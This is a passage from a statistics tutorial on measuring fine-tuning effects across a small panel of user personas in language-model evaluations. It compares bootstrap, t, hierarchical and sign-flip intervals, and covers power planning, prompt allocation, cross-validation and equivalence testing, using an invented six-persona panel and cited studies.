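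Two refinements of the ordinary cluster bootstrap are meant to improve its coverage. Both redraw whole personas as before.

The *studentized bootstrap* estimates the multiplier from the data instead of taking it from a table. Each replicate computes its own mean and its own standard error, and records

$$t^*_b=\frac{\bar y^*_b-\bar y}{\text{SE}^*_b}$$

Replicates with a low standard error produce values of t* far from zero, so the method allows for the chance that the original standard error is also too low. Among the 46,656 possible draws from the invented panel, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* are −3.03 and 2.30. The interval uses them in reverse order, because if a replicate can fall below the estimate, the estimate may likewise fall below the truth. The interval runs from 12 − 2.30 × 5.75 = −1.2 to 12 + 3.03 × 5.75 = 29.4.

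This is a sensible interval. It includes zero, is about as wide as the t interval, and extends higher because the six effects are slightly skewed to the right.

The method can fail badly when some personas have similar effects. Suppose a panel of four has effects of 2, 3, 14 and 20 points. One draw in 16 contains only the first two personas, which makes the standard error tiny or zero and t* enormous. The 2.5th percentile of t* becomes −28, which puts the upper end of the interval at 132 points, although no effect can exceed 100. The t interval for the same panel runs from −4.1 to 23.6. Burnat and Davidson used this kind of bootstrap for rare harmful answers and had the same problem.

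The *BCa bootstrap* (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses the ordinary replicates but takes the interval from different percentiles. The bias correction depends on how many replicates fall below the original estimate, and the acceleration measures skewness from the estimates that leave out one persona at a time. For the invented panel, BCa uses roughly the 3rd and 98th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. The interval moves from 2.0–22.7 to about 2.5–23, which is still much too narrow and excludes zero.

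BCa was designed for skewed or biased statistics. It doesn't replace the normal multiplier with a larger one, so it keeps the percentile interval's main fault. Its skewness estimate is also fragile, because without persona F the remaining five effects are skewed the other way and the correction would change direction.

Either method may be worth using with 20 or more personas and a skewed statistic. For a mean over six personas, the t interval is simpler and safer.

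### A hierarchical model and its prior

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* describes both levels of variation. Each persona has a true effect drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the measured effect is the true effect plus noise. In the invented panel, the noise variance is 40.5. The analyst also supplies *priors*, distributions that describe which values of μ and τ are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the priors with the data gives a *posterior* distribution, and the middle 95% of the posterior for μ is the 95% interval.

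If τ were known, the posterior for μ under a flat prior would be normal, with mean 12 and variance (τ² + 40.5)/6. Since τ is unknown, the model averages over its possible values, weighting each by its prior and by how well it fits the six effects. Six effects are too few to estimate τ precisely. Values of 8 and 22 points both fit reasonably well, and they imply standard errors for μ of about 4 and 9 points.

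The prior on τ therefore has a large influence. This table shows the result for three priors on τ, each with a flat prior on μ. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, and its scale sets how quickly large values become implausible.

| Prior on τ | What it assumes | 95% interval for the mean effect |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 5 | τ is probably below 10 points | 3 to 21 |
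| Half-normal, scale 20 | τ is probably below 40 points | −2 to 26 |
| Flat | all values of τ are equally plausible | −5 to 29 |

All three intervals come from the same data, but the first excludes zero and the other two include it. An evaluator could reach either conclusion by choosing the prior.

The model is still usable, because every method in this section assumes something about τ or the shape of the distribution, and here the assumption is at least visible. The prior can also contain real information. If the same team has run ten similar checks and τ was between 3 and 8 points in all of them, the narrow prior is reasonable and the team can learn more from a panel of six than the t interval suggests. Without such evidence, the narrow prior only assumes away the uncertainty about τ. The analyst should choose the prior before seeing the results and report the interval under at least one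 wider alternative.

The model also gives better estimates for single personas by pulling each measured effect towards the mean, more strongly when noise is large compared with τ. With τ at 12.6, it would lower persona F's effect from 34 to about 29.5, because part of such an extreme value is probably luck.

Some software fits hierarchical models without priors and uses a single best estimate of τ. An interval built from that estimate with the normal multiplier ignores the uncertainty in τ and has the same weakness as the percentile interval.

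### Leaving out one persona at a time

The estimates behind the jackknife are worth reporting in their own right, because they show how much the result depends on any one persona:

| Persona left out | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other five | 15.6 | 14.0 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 7.6 |

The mean stays positive whichever persona the evaluators remove, but without F it falls by more than a third.

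The range from 7.6 to 15.6 is far too narrow to use as a confidence interval. Any two of these means share four of their five personas, so they can't differ much. The range extends only about 0.7 standard errors either side of 12, and an interval of that width would contain the population mean in roughly half of studies.

In a well-known experiment, players from Cornell University's basketball teams each took 100 shots, and the researchers found no evidence that a player who had just scored several times was more likely to score again. In 2018, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo corrected a bias in the analysis and concluded that such streaks were real. Ritzwoller and colleagues report that this conclusion came entirely from one player, Shooter 109, and that without that player the data were insufficient to reject pure chance.

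Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) use the method appropriately in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* They tested whether algorithms that predict individual people's ratings of texts do worse for people who often disagree with others. They had 46 datasets in 16 families and 15 algorithms in six families. They bootstrapped the dataset families but judged six algorithm families too few to bootstrap, so they refitted their regression six times, leaving out a different algorithm family each time. The result changed little whichever family they left out. This shows that the finding does not depend on any one of the algorithm families tested, but it gives no margin of error for new kinds of algorithm.

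Evaluators can also be tempted to drop a persona after seeing leave-one-out results. Without A, the t interval for the invented panel runs from 0.4 to 30.8 and excludes zero. Evaluators have to keep A unless it meets an exclusion criterion they set in advance, such as being a copy of a training persona.

### Choosing a method

The methods disagree about whether the invented panel shows an effect:

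| Method | 95% interval | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.0 to 22.7 | yes |
| BCa bootstrap | about 2.5 to 23 | yes |
| t interval | −2.8 to 26.8 | no |
| Studentized bootstrap | −1.2 to 29.4 | no |
| Sign-flip test, inverted (same as the two-point wild cluster bootstrap) | −6 to 34 | no |
| Hierarchical model, narrow prior on τ | 3 to 21 | yes |
| Hierarchical model, wider half-normal prior on τ | −2 to 26 | no |

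The intervals that exclude zero either underestimate the uncertainty from having six personas or assume that personas differ little. For this panel, the t interval is the best main result, with the sign-flip p-value of 0.094 as a check that doesn't assume normality. An evaluator who computes all seven intervals and reports the most convenient one will get false positives more often than any method's nominal rate, so evaluators should choose the interval in the plan, before anyone sees the scores.

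Other designs call for other methods:

| Design | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One effect per persona, similar numbers of rows | t interval, with the sign-flip test as a check from six personas up | a few personas respond much more strongly than the rest |
| Four or five personas | t interval, with every persona effect shown | normality matters most here, and the sign-flip test cannot reach 0.05 |
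| Two groups of personas | two-sample t interval | very few personas in each group |
| Regression coefficient that can be estimated under each persona | one estimate per persona, then a t interval | noisy estimates if each persona has few rows |
| Regression that needs data from all personas together | wild cluster bootstrap with two-point weights and the hypothesis imposed | explanatory variables that differ between personas |
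| Very unequal numbers of rows | equal-weight mean with a t interval, or jackknife standard errors for a pooled estimate | one persona dominates the pooled estimate |
| Skewed statistic, 20 or more personas | studentized or BCa bootstrap | replicates with tiny standard errors; unreliable skewness estimates |
| Good earlier evidence about τ | hierarchical model under at least two priors | the prior decides the result |
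| Claim about exactly these personas | redraw rows within each persona | readers apply the result to other users |

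## How many personas and how many prompts

Methods for small panels cannot make up for personas that the evaluators never tested. The t interval for the invented panel correctly accounts for having only six personas, but it extends almost 15 points either side of the mean. Evaluators can predict the interval's width before collecting data and choose a panel large enough for their claim.

The planning takes five steps:

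1. State the claim, including the population of personas it covers.
2. Choose the smallest effect that would matter for the decision.
3. Guess the between-persona spread τ and the within-persona noise σ, if possible from earlier checks.
4. Compute the smallest effect that the design would reliably detect, and change the design until this is no larger than the effect in step 2.
5. Simulate the whole study, including the planned analysis.

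Suppose the evaluators in the invented example want to claim that fine-tuning increases corrections on average across their pool of user descriptions. Before the check, they decide that a 12-point increase would justify releasing the model.

### The minimum detectable effect

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For a t interval over persona effects, it is approximately

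$$(t_{0.975}+t_{0.80})\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}{G}}$$

where both t values have G − 1 degrees of freedom. With six personas, the interval excludes zero if the estimate is at least 2.57 standard errors away from it. A true effect of exactly 2.57 standard errors would therefore go undetected in nearly half of studies. Adding the second t value, 0.92, raises the power to about 80%. The sum is 3.49, and multiplying it by the standard error of 5.75 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 20 points.

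If the true effect is 12 points, this design detects it in about 39% of studies, not the 99% that the naive standard error implied.

Miller gives a similar formula for language-model evaluations with many questions. It uses the normal distribution, so the multiplier is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. With six personas, this multiplier would give 16 points instead of 20.

The evaluators could also spread the same 300 rows over more personas:

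| Personas × prompts per persona | Standard error | Multiplier | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 7.7 | 5.36 | 41 points |
| 6 × 50 | 5.75 | 3.49 | 20 points |
| 12 × 25 | 4.5 | 3.08 | 14 points |
| 25 × 12 | 3.6 | 2.92 | 11 points |
| 50 × 6 | 3.1 | 2.86 | 9 points |
| 6 × unlimited | 5.1 | 3.49 | 18 points |

Each persona effect is noisier with 12 prompts than with 50, but the mean of 25 effects measured with 12 prompts each is still more precise than the mean of six measured with 50 each. More personas also lower the multiplier on the standard error, because the evaluators can estimate that error more precisely.

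### Where more prompts stop helping

With six personas, even unlimited prompts would lower the minimum detectable effect only from 20 points to 18. The power to detect a 12-point effect would rise only from 39% to about 47%.

Judd and colleagues, who argued that photographs in psychology experiments are a sample, found the same kind of limit on power. If the number of photographs is fixed, adding participants usually raises power only to a maximum below 100%, and that maximum can be far below 100% when the photographs are few or vary a lot. They mention an analysis of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants judging only 12 people.

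When the number of personas is close to the minimum, adding one can greatly reduce the number of rows needed. To detect 14 points in the invented example, 12 personas need 23 prompts each (276 rows), ten need 51 (510 rows) and nine need 136 (1,224 rows). With eight personas, no number of prompts is enough. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, advises choosing the number and size of clusters together, and suggests plotting power against cluster size to find the point beyond which larger clusters make no material difference.

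Repeated answers to the same prompt add little information if they barely differ. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total. On the main set of 150 items, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, after allowing for whether the response was correct. Ten judgments therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

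By the design effect formula, even unlimited judgments of one item are worth only 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. Here are two of the judge models, under the benchmark's standard prompt:

| Judge model | ρ | 3 judgments | 10 judgments | 20 judgments | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

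Zhang and Martinez measured only the results for ten judgments and extrapolated the others, assuming that every pair of judgments has the same correlation. Their correlations come from one judging task and are weak evidence of how strongly answers under one persona correlate. In the invented panel, ρ is only about 0.07, but the 50 prompts under each persona still carry only as much information as about 11 independent rows. Adding more prompts could raise that to at most about 14.

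Repeating a question helps more when its answers vary a lot. In Miller's example with 198 independent questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

#### Several sources of variation at once

In a study with more than one random factor, each factor limits the effective sample size. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts in a conversation shifts a model's next verdict. The study had 8,387 measurements from 63 test items and 12 models. Items accounted for 6.6% of the variance and models for 2.6%. Temkit adjusted for clustering by item, the larger source of variance, and concluded that the measurements were worth about 870 independent ones.

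That suits a claim about new items for these 12 models. For a claim about new models, the models' share of the variance matters more, although it is smaller, because there are only 12 models to average over. Adding 0.066/63 for the items, 0.026/12 for the models and the small remaining noise gives a variance equivalent to that of about 300 independent measurements. Temkit also says that 870 independent measurements would give 80% power for a standardised effect of about 0.10 at a significance level corrected for 22 tests. The usual formula gives about 0.13 at that level, and 0.10 only at the ordinary 5% level. Temkit's reported effect of 0.17 is larger than either.

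### The best number of prompts per persona

For a fixed number of rows, the table of designs supports using as many personas as possible. But someone has to write each persona and check that it doesn't copy another, and human graders may need time to learn it.

Let a new persona cost a, and each row under it cost b. The total budget is then B = G(a + mb). Substituting G = B/(a + mb) into the variance of the panel mean gives

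$$\frac{(\tau^2+\sigma^2/m)(a+mb)}{B}=\frac{\tau^2a+\sigma^2b+\tau^2bm+\sigma^2a/m}{B}$$

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$m^*=\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

In the invented example σ/τ is about 3.6, which gives:

| Cost of a persona, in rows | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
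| Best number of prompts per persona | 4 | 11 | 18 | 36 | 50 |

Using 50 prompts per persona would be the best choice only if setting up a persona took as much work as 195 rows. If it takes as much as 25 rows, the original panel of six personas takes as much work as 6 × (25 + 50) = 450 rows. The same work would cover ten personas with 20 prompts each, and the minimum detectable effect would fall from 20 points to 16.

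At this cost, using half or twice the best number of prompts raises the standard error by only about 6%. When in doubt, evaluators should choose more personas and fewer prompts, because the formula ignores that the t multiplier shrinks as personas are added. The invented pool already contains many more descriptions, so its evaluators could draw more with almost no extra work.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar optimum for dividing a budget between test items and repeated calls per item. More items reduce the variance from differences between items, and more calls reduce the noise. The size of the benchmark limits the number of items, just as the size of the pool limits how many personas evaluators can draw.

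#### Giving personas different prompts

The calculations so far assume that each persona has its own randomly drawn prompts. If all personas share one set, using few prompts can be a bad choice. If the prompts' own effects have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, six personas sharing 50 prompts give a standard error of 6.4 points for a claim about new personas and new prompts. With 25 personas sharing 12 prompts, the standard error rises to about 6.7 points, because the 12 prompts alone contribute 400/12 = 33 to the variance.

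If each of the 25 personas has 12 prompts of its own, there are 300 different prompts and the standard error is about 3.6. Judd and colleagues point out that, for the same number of responses per person, this kind of design is always more powerful than one in which everyone responds to the same items. When items are scarce, they suggest a compromise in which each group of participants shares its own set. Five groups of five personas, with 12 prompts for each group, would need 60 prompts and give a standard error of about 4.3.

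Pairing still works in all these designs, because each prompt goes to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

### What different claims cost

The number of personas also depends on what the evaluators want to say. With 50 prompts per persona, the same τ and σ as before and 80% power, the invented example would need:

| Claim | If the truth is | Personas needed |
|---|---|---|
| The mean effect isn't zero | 12 points | 13 |
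| The mean effect is above 5 points | 12 points | 34 |
| The mean effect differs between two types of persona | a difference of 12 points | 46 (23 of each type) |
| The mean effect is within 5 points of zero | exactly 0 | 70 |
| The mean effect is within 5 points of zero | 2 points | about 140 |

Showing that the effect exceeds 5 points is harder than showing that it exceeds zero because the estimate has less room for error. A true effect of 12 points, for example, is only 7 points above the 5-point threshold.

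The last two rows are for equivalence testing, which is used to show that an effect is too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% interval has to lie between −5 and 5. Even if the true effect is zero, the interval can extend past either limit, so the standard error has to be very small. If the true effect is 2 points, the interval tends to be centered closer to one limit, and the required panel size doubles.

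Comparisons between types of persona need more personas than an estimate of the overall effect because each type's mean comes from only half of the panel. Each mean has twice the variance of the full panel's mean, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again, to four times the full panel's. The standard error is therefore twice as large. With three experts and three novices, the minimum detectable difference would be about 43 points. Differences between types are also often smaller than the overall effect, and detecting a difference of 6 points would take about 176 personas.

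If the goal is instead a precise estimate, about 33 personas would give a 95% interval that typically extends 5 points on either side of the mean, whatever the true effect.

Some claims concern how common a reaction is rather than the mean effect. If nobody in the panel reacts in some unusual way, the evaluators need at least 29 personas to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten users would. With 28, a reaction that one in ten users had would still be absent from the panel slightly more than 5% of the time.

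A claim about a short, complete list of personas requires testing fewer of them for the same precision. If a company has exactly 40 customer profiles and evaluators test a random 20, they have observed half of the population. The part of the variance due to τ then shrinks by the factor 1 − 20/40, and the standard error falls from about 3.2 to 2.4 points. Qiu found that omitting such corrections made predicted differences in precision between designs wrong by 13% to 35% in real benchmarks, because the designs used a large share of the benchmarks' few sources.

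### How little a pilot shows about the spread

All these numbers depend on τ, which the evaluators have to guess. They could estimate it from a small *pilot* study, but six personas would give a very imprecise answer. If the invented panel were the pilot, the estimated standard deviation of its persona effects would be 14.1 points, and the 95% interval already given for their variance would put it between about 8.8 and 34.5. Detecting an effect of 12 points would take seven personas at the low end of that range and 68 at the high end.

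Treating the estimated standard deviation of 14.1 points as exact gives 13 personas, which could easily be too few. A more cautious plan uses a value that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed, such as the upper limit of a one-sided 80% interval. That limit is about 21 points, which would require 26 personas. A pilot with 20 personas would narrow the 95% interval to roughly 11 to 21 points, but a team that can test 20 personas may not need a pilot.

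The estimate of τ² can also be zero or negative, either by chance when there are few personas or because the scores have no room to vary. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of language models that check an agent's planned actions before it carries them out, had 31 test cases in 17 task clusters. Its estimates of the intraclass correlation ranged from 0 to 0.60. In one condition the models rejected nearly every case and the estimate was stuck at zero. The study warns against taking this as evidence that the cases were independent. A persona pilot would have the same problem if the baseline model already corrected almost every mistake.

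Qiu tested how well pilot studies predict the precision lost when a fixed number of mathematics problems comes from only ten templates. The predictions were mostly between 38% too low and 20% too high with pilots based on six source questions, and between 11% too low and 16% too high with 15. The 15-question pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 for one of the evaluations it was meant to plan. Qiu concludes that such a pilot is worthwhile only if the team reuses the estimate.

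Using earlier results requires no new runs. For a benchmark of programming tasks, Qiu used the public results of only three earlier systems, and the typical error for new systems was about 1%. But individual systems differed a lot, and Qiu warns that the correlation is specific to a particular combination of model and benchmark. For persona checks, the best guide would be old results for the same behaviour and a similar intervention. The spread of the baseline model's scores alone is a poor guide, because τ describes how differently personas respond to the change.

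#### Power computed from the result

Calculating power from the observed effect after the check adds nothing to the p-value, because both depend only on the number of personas and the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. The observed effect of 12 points gives a power of 39%, but so would any result from a panel of six with p = 0.091, so this figure can't explain why the result was inconclusive. Even a result with p exactly 0.05 would give only about 54%, so every inconclusive result would seem to come from a study with low power.

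The power to detect an effect chosen before the check, by contrast, describes the design. Once the data exist, the interval from −2.8 to 26.8 is more useful than either figure because it shows which effects are still plausible.

Planning the next study around the observed effect is also risky, especially if the team only follows up results whose intervals exclude zero. With a standard error of 5.75 points, an estimate has to be above 14.8 points for its interval to exclude zero. If the true effect were 8 points, every such estimate would be at least 85% too high, and a panel sized from it would be much too small.

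### Checking the plan by simulation

The formula assumes that persona effects follow a normal distribution and that the evaluators use a t interval. A simulation can test the plan under other conditions:

1. Choose a population of persona effects with the mean from step 2 of the plan.
2. Draw G personas from it, and generate m scores for each, on the scale that the grader actually uses.
3. Run the complete planned analysis, including any exclusions.
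4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the interval excludes zero.
5. Repeat everything with a mean effect of zero, to check the rate of false alarms.

In the earlier population with 10% strong responders, the mean is 12 points but τ is 21 instead of 12.6, so a panel of 13 personas would have roughly 45% power instead of 80%. About a quarter of such panels would contain no strong responders.

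*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which concerns repeated questions about brands, says that textbook power formulas don't suit language models because repeated queries aren't independent and the scores often contain many zeros or pile up at the ends of the scale. It also says that the US standards agency NIST recommends using mixed models, which represent the dependence explicitly, and estimating power by simulation.

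A power simulation only helps if it matches the study's design. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether LLM agents discriminate, first simulated one call per case, although the real study averaged the results of two or three. Correcting this about doubled the estimated power. With 12 matched sets of cases and an effect of half a standard deviation, the power was 0.33 with two calls per case and 0.48 with three.

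The benchmark recommends 36 matched sets with three calls rather than 50 sets with two, partly because the third call gives a better estimate of the noise. Both designs had a simulated power of 0.97. But if the sets also differ in how strongly the agents discriminate, extra calls can't reduce that variation, and 50 sets would be the safer choice.

### Dividing scarce personas between training and testing

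Developers sometimes need personas for training as well as testing. Each persona used in training may improve the model, but it leaves one fewer for the held-out test, which makes the test less precise. Suppose developers have 24 suitable personas. With the earlier values and 50 prompts per persona, the minimum detectable effect would be 20 points if they hold out six, 12.5 if they hold out 12, and about 10 if they hold out 18.

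The claim determines how many personas the test needs. To detect an effect of 12 points, the developers would set aside 13 of the 24 personas at random and train on the other 11. There is no general formula for the best split, because nobody knows in advance how much the learned effect depends on the number of training personas. If training doesn't need personas, as when Gilg and colleagues fitted their steering direction without any, all 24 can be used for the test.

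Like near-copies, related personas have to stay on the same side of the split. Qiu first divided mathematics templates into pilot and test sets separately for each level of difficulty. No template was in both sets, but templates at different levels came from the same original questions. In the 20 splits, 28 to 37 of the pilot's original questions, about 35 on average, were also in the test set. Correcting this hardly changed the results for single attempts, but it lowered the estimated correlation for a score based on 16 attempts from 0.42 to 0.28. Part of that drop may have occurred because the new pilot had fewer distinct questions.

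#### Cross-validation by persona

*Cross-validation* lets the developers use every persona for both training and testing. They divide the 24 personas into six groups of four, called *folds*. They train a model on five folds, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each fold has been the test set once. This gives 24 held-out persona effects from six training runs.

Any choice that depends on persona data, such as the steering strength, has to happen again within each run using only the training folds.

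The 24 effects look like a panel of 24 but aren't independent. Personas in the same fold are tested on the same fine-tuned model, so they share its peculiarities. The models from different runs are also related, since any two of them have 16 of their 20 training personas in common. Let v be the variance of one measured persona effect, c₁ the covariance between effects in the same fold, and c₂ the covariance between effects in different folds. With h personas per fold, the variance of the mean is

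$$\frac{v+(h-1)c_1+(G-h)c_2}{G}$$

Suppose v is 198.4, as in the invented panel, c₁ is 20 and c₂ is 10. Each covariance is small compared with v, but they add up because each persona has three others in its fold and 20 outside it. The standard error is about 4.4 points, whereas treating the 24 effects as independent gives about 2.9.

The developers can't reliably correct for this from the same results. If shared personas make all six models slightly too good, all 24 effects shift together, and the spread between them doesn't show the shift. In 2004, Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation computed from a single full run is unbiased for every distribution. Repeating the procedure with the same personas divided into different folds can average out the luck of one division, but it adds no new personas.

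Cross-validation measures the average result of training on 20 personas, while the developers will probably release a seventh model trained on all 24. It is a good way to compare training methods when personas are scarce, but a separate test panel, even a small one, is better for a claim about the released model.

### Reducing variance without adding personas

The paired design, which tests both models on the same personas, already makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose personas' usual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the evaluators tested the original model on six personas and the fine-tuned model on six others, the standard error would be about 13 points instead of 5.75, even with twice as many personas.

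*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) uses pairing to compare two ways of giving a model feedback on code. Each of seven models attempted the same 36 tasks 13 times with each kind of feedback. For the local models, both attempts in a pair also used the same random seed. Each model made 936 attempts in total, but a claim about new tasks still depends on only 36 tasks.

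Miller also suggests a way to remove sampling noise when a model answers a question with a single token (a word or part of a word), without reasoning first. Evaluators can use the model's probability for the correct token instead of a sampled answer. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, for this purpose, because that changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that repeated answers would average out into differences between questions, which repeated answers can't average out. In a persona check, either approach could at most reduce σ, so neither could bring the minimum detectable effect for six personas below 18 points.

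To reduce the contribution of τ, evaluators need to know something about the personas. In a *stratified* panel, they divide the pool into types and draw personas at random within each type, in proportion to its share of the pool. Suppose half of the pool are experts with a mean effect of 4 points and half are novices with a mean effect of 20. The difference between the types accounts for 64 of the 157.9 in τ². A panel with three of each always matches the pool's mix, so this difference no longer adds to the variance of the estimate, and the standard error falls from 5.75 to 4.7 points.

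The minimum detectable effect improves less, from 20 points to about 18, because estimating a separate mean for each type leaves four degrees of freedom instead of five. With 12 personas, it would fall from 12.5 points to about 10.4. If the panel has equal numbers of each type but the pool does not, the evaluators have to weight each type's results by its share of the pool.

They can also make this adjustment after drawing the sample if they know each type's share of the pool. When Qiu adjusted for the difficulty of programming tasks, the standard deviation of the scores fell to about 5.5 percentage points in every design, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random without the adjustment.

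A numerical characteristic, or *covariate*, works in a similar way. The evaluators might know how sceptical each persona in the pool is on a scale from 1 to 10. They fit a line relating the measured persona effects to scepticism and take the predicted effect at the pool's average scepticism. If scepticism and the effect have a correlation of r, the line leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance between measured persona effects unexplained.

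With six personas, this helps only if the correlation is strong. Fitting the line uses up one degree of freedom, so a correlation of 0.5 would lower the minimum detectable effect from 20 points to 18.5 at best, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise it slightly. Evaluators should therefore choose at most one covariate for a small panel before they see the results. Trying several and keeping the one that gives the narrowest interval would make the interval too narrow.

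Choosing similar personas also lowers τ, but Judd and colleagues note that the result then applies only to an equally uniform population. A panel of polite professionals might need fewer personas, but it would support a claim only about polite professionals.

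## Which claims a wide interval allows and which it blocks

Evaluators who have tested only six personas still have to write a sentence about the result. In the invented example, the mean effect is 12 points and the 95% t interval for the whole pool of descriptions runs from −2.8 to 26.8. People commonly want to make one of six claims about such a check, and each requires something different from the data:

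| Claim about the pool | What it requires | Invented panel |
|---|---|---|
| The effect transfers | 95% interval entirely above 0 | starts at −2.8 |
| It exceeds a useful size, say 5 points | 95% interval entirely above 5 | starts at −2.8 |
| It is absent | no interval can show this | includes 0, but also 24 |
| It is negligible, say within 5 points of zero | 90% interval entirely between −5 and 5 | 0.4 to 23.6 |
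| It holds for every persona | a count of personas, not an interval for the mean | positive under 5 of 6 |
| It is larger in one group | 95% interval for the difference excludes 0 | −17 to 44 for one split |

The panel supports none of these claims, but it supports others. The whole interval lies above −5, so the evaluators can write that fine-tuning doesn't lower corrections by more than 5 points on average in this pool. They can also rule out an average increase of 30 points. If they limit the claim to personas A to F, the standard error is 2.6 points and the interval runs from about 6.9 to 17.1, so the average effect on those six is clearly positive.

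### A positive effect, or a useful one

The 90% interval, 0.4 to 23.6, excludes zero, but evaluators can report it instead only if they planned to. If the true mean is zero, a 90% interval excludes it in 10% of studies, and lies above zero in half of those. The evaluators could claim transfer here, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.046, if their plan named a one-sided test for an increase at the 5% level and they would have treated any decrease as a failure to transfer. If they switch to this test after seeing a positive effect, and would have switched to the opposite test after a negative one, their false positive rate is 10%.

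Showing that an effect is large enough to be useful is harder than showing that it is positive. The estimate matches the evaluators' release criterion of 12 points, but it would still reach 12 in about 43% of studies if the true mean were 11. The evaluators can claim that the effect exceeds a threshold only if the lower end of the interval is above that threshold. An interval from 1 to 4 points would show that the effect transfers but is too small to be useful.

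### No effect, or a negligible one

The data also don't support the claim that the effect "did not generalise to held-out personas", even though the interval includes zero. The estimate is 12 points, so the six results fit an effect of 24 points as well as they fit an effect of zero, and they fit 12 better than either.

The mistake matters most when the behaviour is harmful. If the same numbers measured a change in dangerous medical advice, "no significant increase" would sound reassuring even though the interval included an average increase of 25 percentage points. A developer could make that finding more likely by testing fewer personas.

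No amount of data can establish that an effect is exactly zero. Evaluators can instead use equivalence testing, here with the earlier margin of 5 points either side of zero. It consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the mean could be −5 or lower. The estimate is 17 points above −5, or 2.96 standard errors, which gives p = 0.016. The test rejects this possibility.
2. Test whether the mean could be 5 or higher. To reject this, the estimate would have to lie well below 5, but it is 7 points above. The p-value is 0.86.

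The evaluators can claim equivalence only if both one-sided tests reject, so the larger p-value decides the result. Checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin gives the same result, because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side. The true mean can't be both below −5 and above 5, so at most one test can make a false rejection, and the overall error rate doesn't exceed 5%.

In the example, 0.4 is inside the margin but 23.6 is far outside it. The panel would pass only with a margin above 23.6 points, which is too large to call negligible. The evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the data, based on what matters to users, because afterward they could always pick one wide enough to pass.

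#### Sixteen personas and a deliberately cautious interval

In Nakajima's panel of sixteen GPT-4.1 personas, measured cooperation was higher in games with a 90% chance of continuing than in games with a 10% chance. The difference was 0.083 under one wording of the instructions (the interval from −0.171 to +0.330 given earlier) and 0.078 under the other (−0.181 to +0.330). Nakajima concludes that the data establish neither a response nor the lack of one. Both intervals include an increase of 0.3, which would be large on a scale from 0 to 1.

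The same panel's average cooperation was within a preregistered reference range of 0.36 to 0.63 in three of the four conditions and missed it by 0.011 in the fourth. Passing this check in all four would not have validated the learned effect, because cooperation could still have risen or fallen by as much as 0.27 between conditions.

The interval is wide partly because each persona played few games and partly because of how Nakajima calculated it. The cooperation rate is the average of two shares, the share of games in which at least one of the two players cooperated in the first round and the share in which both did. Two shares under two conditions require four intervals. Nakajima used exact binomial intervals and divided the 5% error among them, which leaves 1.25% for each and makes all four wider. The lower end of the interval for the change is the lowest plausible rate in one condition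 minus the highest plausible rate in the other. The change could be that low only if the two rates were at opposite extremes at once.

This method doesn't use the pairing of personas across conditions. A rough calculation from the variances that Nakajima reports suggests how much the method matters:

| Method | Distance either side of +0.083 |
|---|---|
| Nakajima's exact bounds | about 0.25 |
| Ordinary interval for two independent sets of 96 games | about 0.13 |
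| Only the variation between games under the same persona | about 0.05 |

The second method's interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.21, which is still inconclusive. The third method's interval would exclude zero, and in principle this method suits a claim about these sixteen personas. But its interval is too narrow here because many personas made nearly the same choices in all six games, so their measured variation is close to zero. Six identical games are weak evidence that a persona never varies, and Nakajima's method was designed to allow for this. The response is therefore poorly measured, and about half of the published interval's width comes from using a conservative method.

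### Every persona, or the next one

An interval for the mean can't show that an effect holds for every persona. Even if the evaluators knew that the mean was 12 points and τ was 12.6, about one persona in six would have a negative effect, assuming the effects are normally distributed across personas.

Counting the personas with a positive effect addresses the claim directly. Suppose all six personas had shown an increase. If a share p of the pool responds positively, six random personas all do so with probability p⁶. This probability is 5% when

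$$p = 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.61$$

so six positive results out of six would show, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 61% of the pool responds positively. In the invented panel, five of the six are positive, which lowers the limit to about 42%. To claim that more than 95% respond positively, the evaluators would need 59 personas, all with positive effects.

These limits also assume that the sign of each persona's effect is known. With 50 prompts, each persona effect has a standard error of 6.4 points, so the true effect could easily be slightly positive for persona A, whose estimate is −6, and slightly negative for persona B, whose estimate is 2. To claim that all its characters respond positively, a company with exactly these six would need a separate interval above zero for each, but only D, E and F have one.

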